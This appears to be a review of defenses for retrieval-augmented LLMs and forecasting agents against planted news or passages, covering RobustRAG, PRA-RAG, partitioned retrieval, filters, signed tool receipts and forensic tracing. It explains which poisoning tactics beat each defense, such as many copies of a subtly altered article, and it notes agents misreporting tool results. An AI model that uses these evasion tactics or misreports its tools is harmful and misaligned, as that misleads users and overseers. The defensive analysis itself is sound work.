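Suppose a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least three answers, and one passage is planted. Keywords in three or more genuine answers are always kept, and those in fewer than two are always dropped. The attacker can therefore control only whether keywords in exactly two genuine answers are kept. The researchers generate a final answer for every possible combination of these keywords and record the worst one. This covers anything the planted passage could say, even if the attacker knows the whole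 system.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when no malicious text had been planted, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under attack, though attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed on the rest. In tests with real attacks, success rates for the attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, and most of the tests planted one in ten. The top results for many questions contain only one or two useful genuine passages, and these have to outnumber the planted ones. Calculating the guarantee requires knowing the correct answer and which passages are genuine, so the 38% describes a test set and can't be used to certify an answer to a new question.

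### What PRA-RAG guarantees

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among retrieved passages before the model writes anything. With its usual settings, the system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and turns each group into an embedding. It then finds the group at the center of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It averages the embeddings of that group's three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model.

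The method relies on most of the groups being clean. With K passages, groups of n and e planted passages, the condition is:

C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With one planted passage among eight, C(7, 3) = 35 of the 56 groups of three are clean, so the condition holds. With two, only C(6, 3) = 20 are clean, so the condition fails. A vote among eight separate answers could in theory withstand three planted passages, so this guarantee covers fewer attacks.

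Tan and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, which limits how far the planted text can move the combined embedding but not how wrong the answer can be. They measure the movement as an angle in radians, where 0 means the same direction and about 1.57 means unrelated. Under attack, their average limits ranged from 0.84 to 2.34, so many of them allow a large change in meaning. The proof also requires clean and poisoned passages to be far enough apart in the embedding space, although Tan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they make no strict assumption of this kind.

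The defense performed better in tests than its guarantee. With the Mistral-7B model on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 46% with no defense and 9% with RobustRAG. A typical answer took 6 seconds, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. When no passages were poisoned, the defense lowered Mistral's accuracy from 61% to 60% and that of another model, Vicuna, from 67% to 53%. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages in eight. If that means two passages were poisoned, the guarantee doesn't apply to these tests.

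### Splitting up a news archive

A forecast is a number, so a system can take the median of forecasts made from different articles. Lu and Zhang tested this with one forecast from each article their system kept, plus one made with no article. When no articles were planted, the forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 (lower is better), because it no longer treated a large number of articles as evidence for "yes". A single planted article flipped 18% of forecasts, not far above the rate expected by chance. Five planted articles flipped 52%, because they supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts.

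Zhang and Stadie used partitioned retrieval, randomly splitting their archive into eight parts before the search. They made one forecast from each part and took the median. A single planted article reversed 15% of opposing forecasts. Four articles that told the same invented story from different angles reversed 38%, so the split archive was no safer than an ordinary one.

Simple arithmetic shows why copies help. If m copies each land in one of eight parts at random, the expected number of parts that contain at least one is:

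8 × (1 − (7/8)^m)

Four copies reach 3.3 parts on average, and 16 reach 7.1. The search won't always find a copy in a part that has one, but 16 copies give the attacker a good chance of reaching most of the forecasts.

The researchers intended a single article to reach at most one forecast in eight (12.5%), but it reached 14%. This is probably because they assigned 220-word passages to the parts rather than whole articles, so an article two or three passages long could end up in more than one part. An operator could avoid this by keeping each article in one part, or better still, by keeping everything from one publisher in the same part.

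### Two defenses together

Splitting the archive fails against copied passages, and a filter that uses a model to detect fabricated passages fails when an attacker changes one fact in a genuine article. Zhang and Stadie combined the two defenses by running the filter inside each of the archive's eight parts. The figures below are the percentages of opposing forecasts that reversed. In an ordinary eight-forecast system, 9% reverse by chance alone.

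| Planted in the archive | Split archive | Split archive and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented articles, different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| 1 genuine article with a changed fact | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 copies of the changed article | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 copies | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 copies | 25.9% | 17.9% |

The combination stopped all the attacks with four articles. It failed against sixteen copies of a changed article, by a rule the researchers set before the test. That judgment is fair, but 18% is only about nine points above chance, and the last row covers 42 questions. The filter let through about half of the changed copies, so most of the remaining protection came from the median.

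The defense has substantial drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It changed 29% of the forecaster's decisions, compared with 9% when the researchers reran the ordinary system. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. The filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. Each question needed 48 model calls, 40 to check passages and eight to make forecasts, while a basic forecaster makes one.

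The operator also has to control the index, the searchable copy of the archive, to split it. A system that searches the open web can't do that, and the web-searching forecasters found planted articles most often. Such a system could instead give each of its agents a different set of websites, but Zhang and Stadie didn't test this.

They suggest two further measures, also untested. The first is to require several independent sources before believing a report, but true news often starts with one source, so a forecaster would react late to a genuine exclusive. The second is to group near-identical articles and count each group as a single source, which would remove the advantage of publishing 16 copies. Grouping might also expose the changed fact, since the genuine article would often be in the same group with a different figure.

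### Finding the cause afterwards

Some false data will get through, and an investigator then needs to know what the system received and what it did as a result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call. The software that runs the agent creates the receipt and signs it with a secret key that the model never has. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the reply, and selected facts such as the number of results.

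Receipts are good at exposing an agent that misreports what its tools returned. If an email search returned three messages and the agent claims five, the receipt shows the mismatch. In 1,800 invented scenarios, a third of them with no errors, the system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. The 91% may be slightly high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

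A receipt doesn't help if the tool itself returns a false value. Basu acknowledges that an attacker who controls the tool could produce answers labeled "Fully Verified" that contain false information. A smaller gap is that the signature in the published formula covers the hashes, tool name and time, but not the number of results or the selected facts, so an investigator should recalculate those from the saved reply.

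Receipts alone are not enough to trace a bad decision. In the invented Nvidia example by Ren and colleagues, once the reviewer has found the false headline, they trace every later decision that relied on it. They can leave alone a bond trade made on the day between the two share purchases, because it didn't rely on the headline. The broker's statement, which the agent can't edit, also shows 2,800 shares where the agent recorded 3,000.

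Rerunning a decision with and without the suspect headline can show whether it mattered, but one rerun of each isn't enough. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models repeated a decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Suppose an agent buys in 90% of runs with the headline and 30% without it. A single pair of runs gives the same decision both times with probability:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

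About a third of such tests would wrongly suggest that the headline had no effect. Teams of agents are even harder to investigate. On one benchmark of failed runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) studies how to trace a wrong answer from an ordinary RAG system to the poisoned texts behind it. Its results include detection accuracies of 90% to 96% with no poisoned texts missed, but also accuracies of 52% and 55%. In those weaker results, false-positive rates of 48% and 45% would leave an investigator with many clean texts to rule out. This tracing starts with an answer that someone already knows is wrong, so it can help clean up a knowledge base but can't prevent the first mistake.

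### What regulators ask for

Financial regulators say more about keeping records than about whether the data in them is true. Ren and colleagues compare the main texts. US rules require securities brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a log that can be used to restore anything changed or deleted. European rules on algorithmic trading require testing, live monitoring and records. In a February 2026 briefing, the EU's markets regulator said that firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others.

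The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. Algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these requirements may not cover trading agents. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

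US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026, and the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. British and Canadian principles cover AI models that inform business decisions, although the revised Canadian guideline takes effect only in May 2027.

None of the texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed sets a format for an agent's records. The American and European record-keeping rules also leave open whether a firm must keep the agent's prompts, retrieved passages and changes to its memory, which an investigator would need to trace a planted article. Even a firm that follows the storage rules exactly could be accurately storing a false price.

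### What each check can and can't detect

Some of these checks identify a false item, while others only limit its effect.

| Check | Detects or withstands | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | Changes made after signing, impostors without the key | False data signed by the real sender |
| Encrypted connection | Changes made on the way | Changes made before sending or after arrival |
| Version log | Unexpected edits and the account that made them | A false entry that looks like routine work, or one made with a stolen login |
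| Allow-list with verified domains | Articles from unknown publishers | False stories on approved sites or paid wires |
| Range and jump limits | Impossible values, sudden large errors | Small errors, slow drift |
| Staleness check | Stopped feeds, old messages sent again | False values with a current time |
| Median of independent feeds | A minority of false feeds | A false majority, resold data, small shifts within the honest range |
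| Partitioned retrieval | A few planted passages | Copies that reach most of the parts |
| Model that judges each passage | Most invented stories, with many false alarms | A genuine article with one fact changed |
| Signed tool receipt | An agent that misreports a tool's reply | A tool that returns false data |
| Decision record | Which decisions used an item already known to be false | Whether an item is false in the first place |
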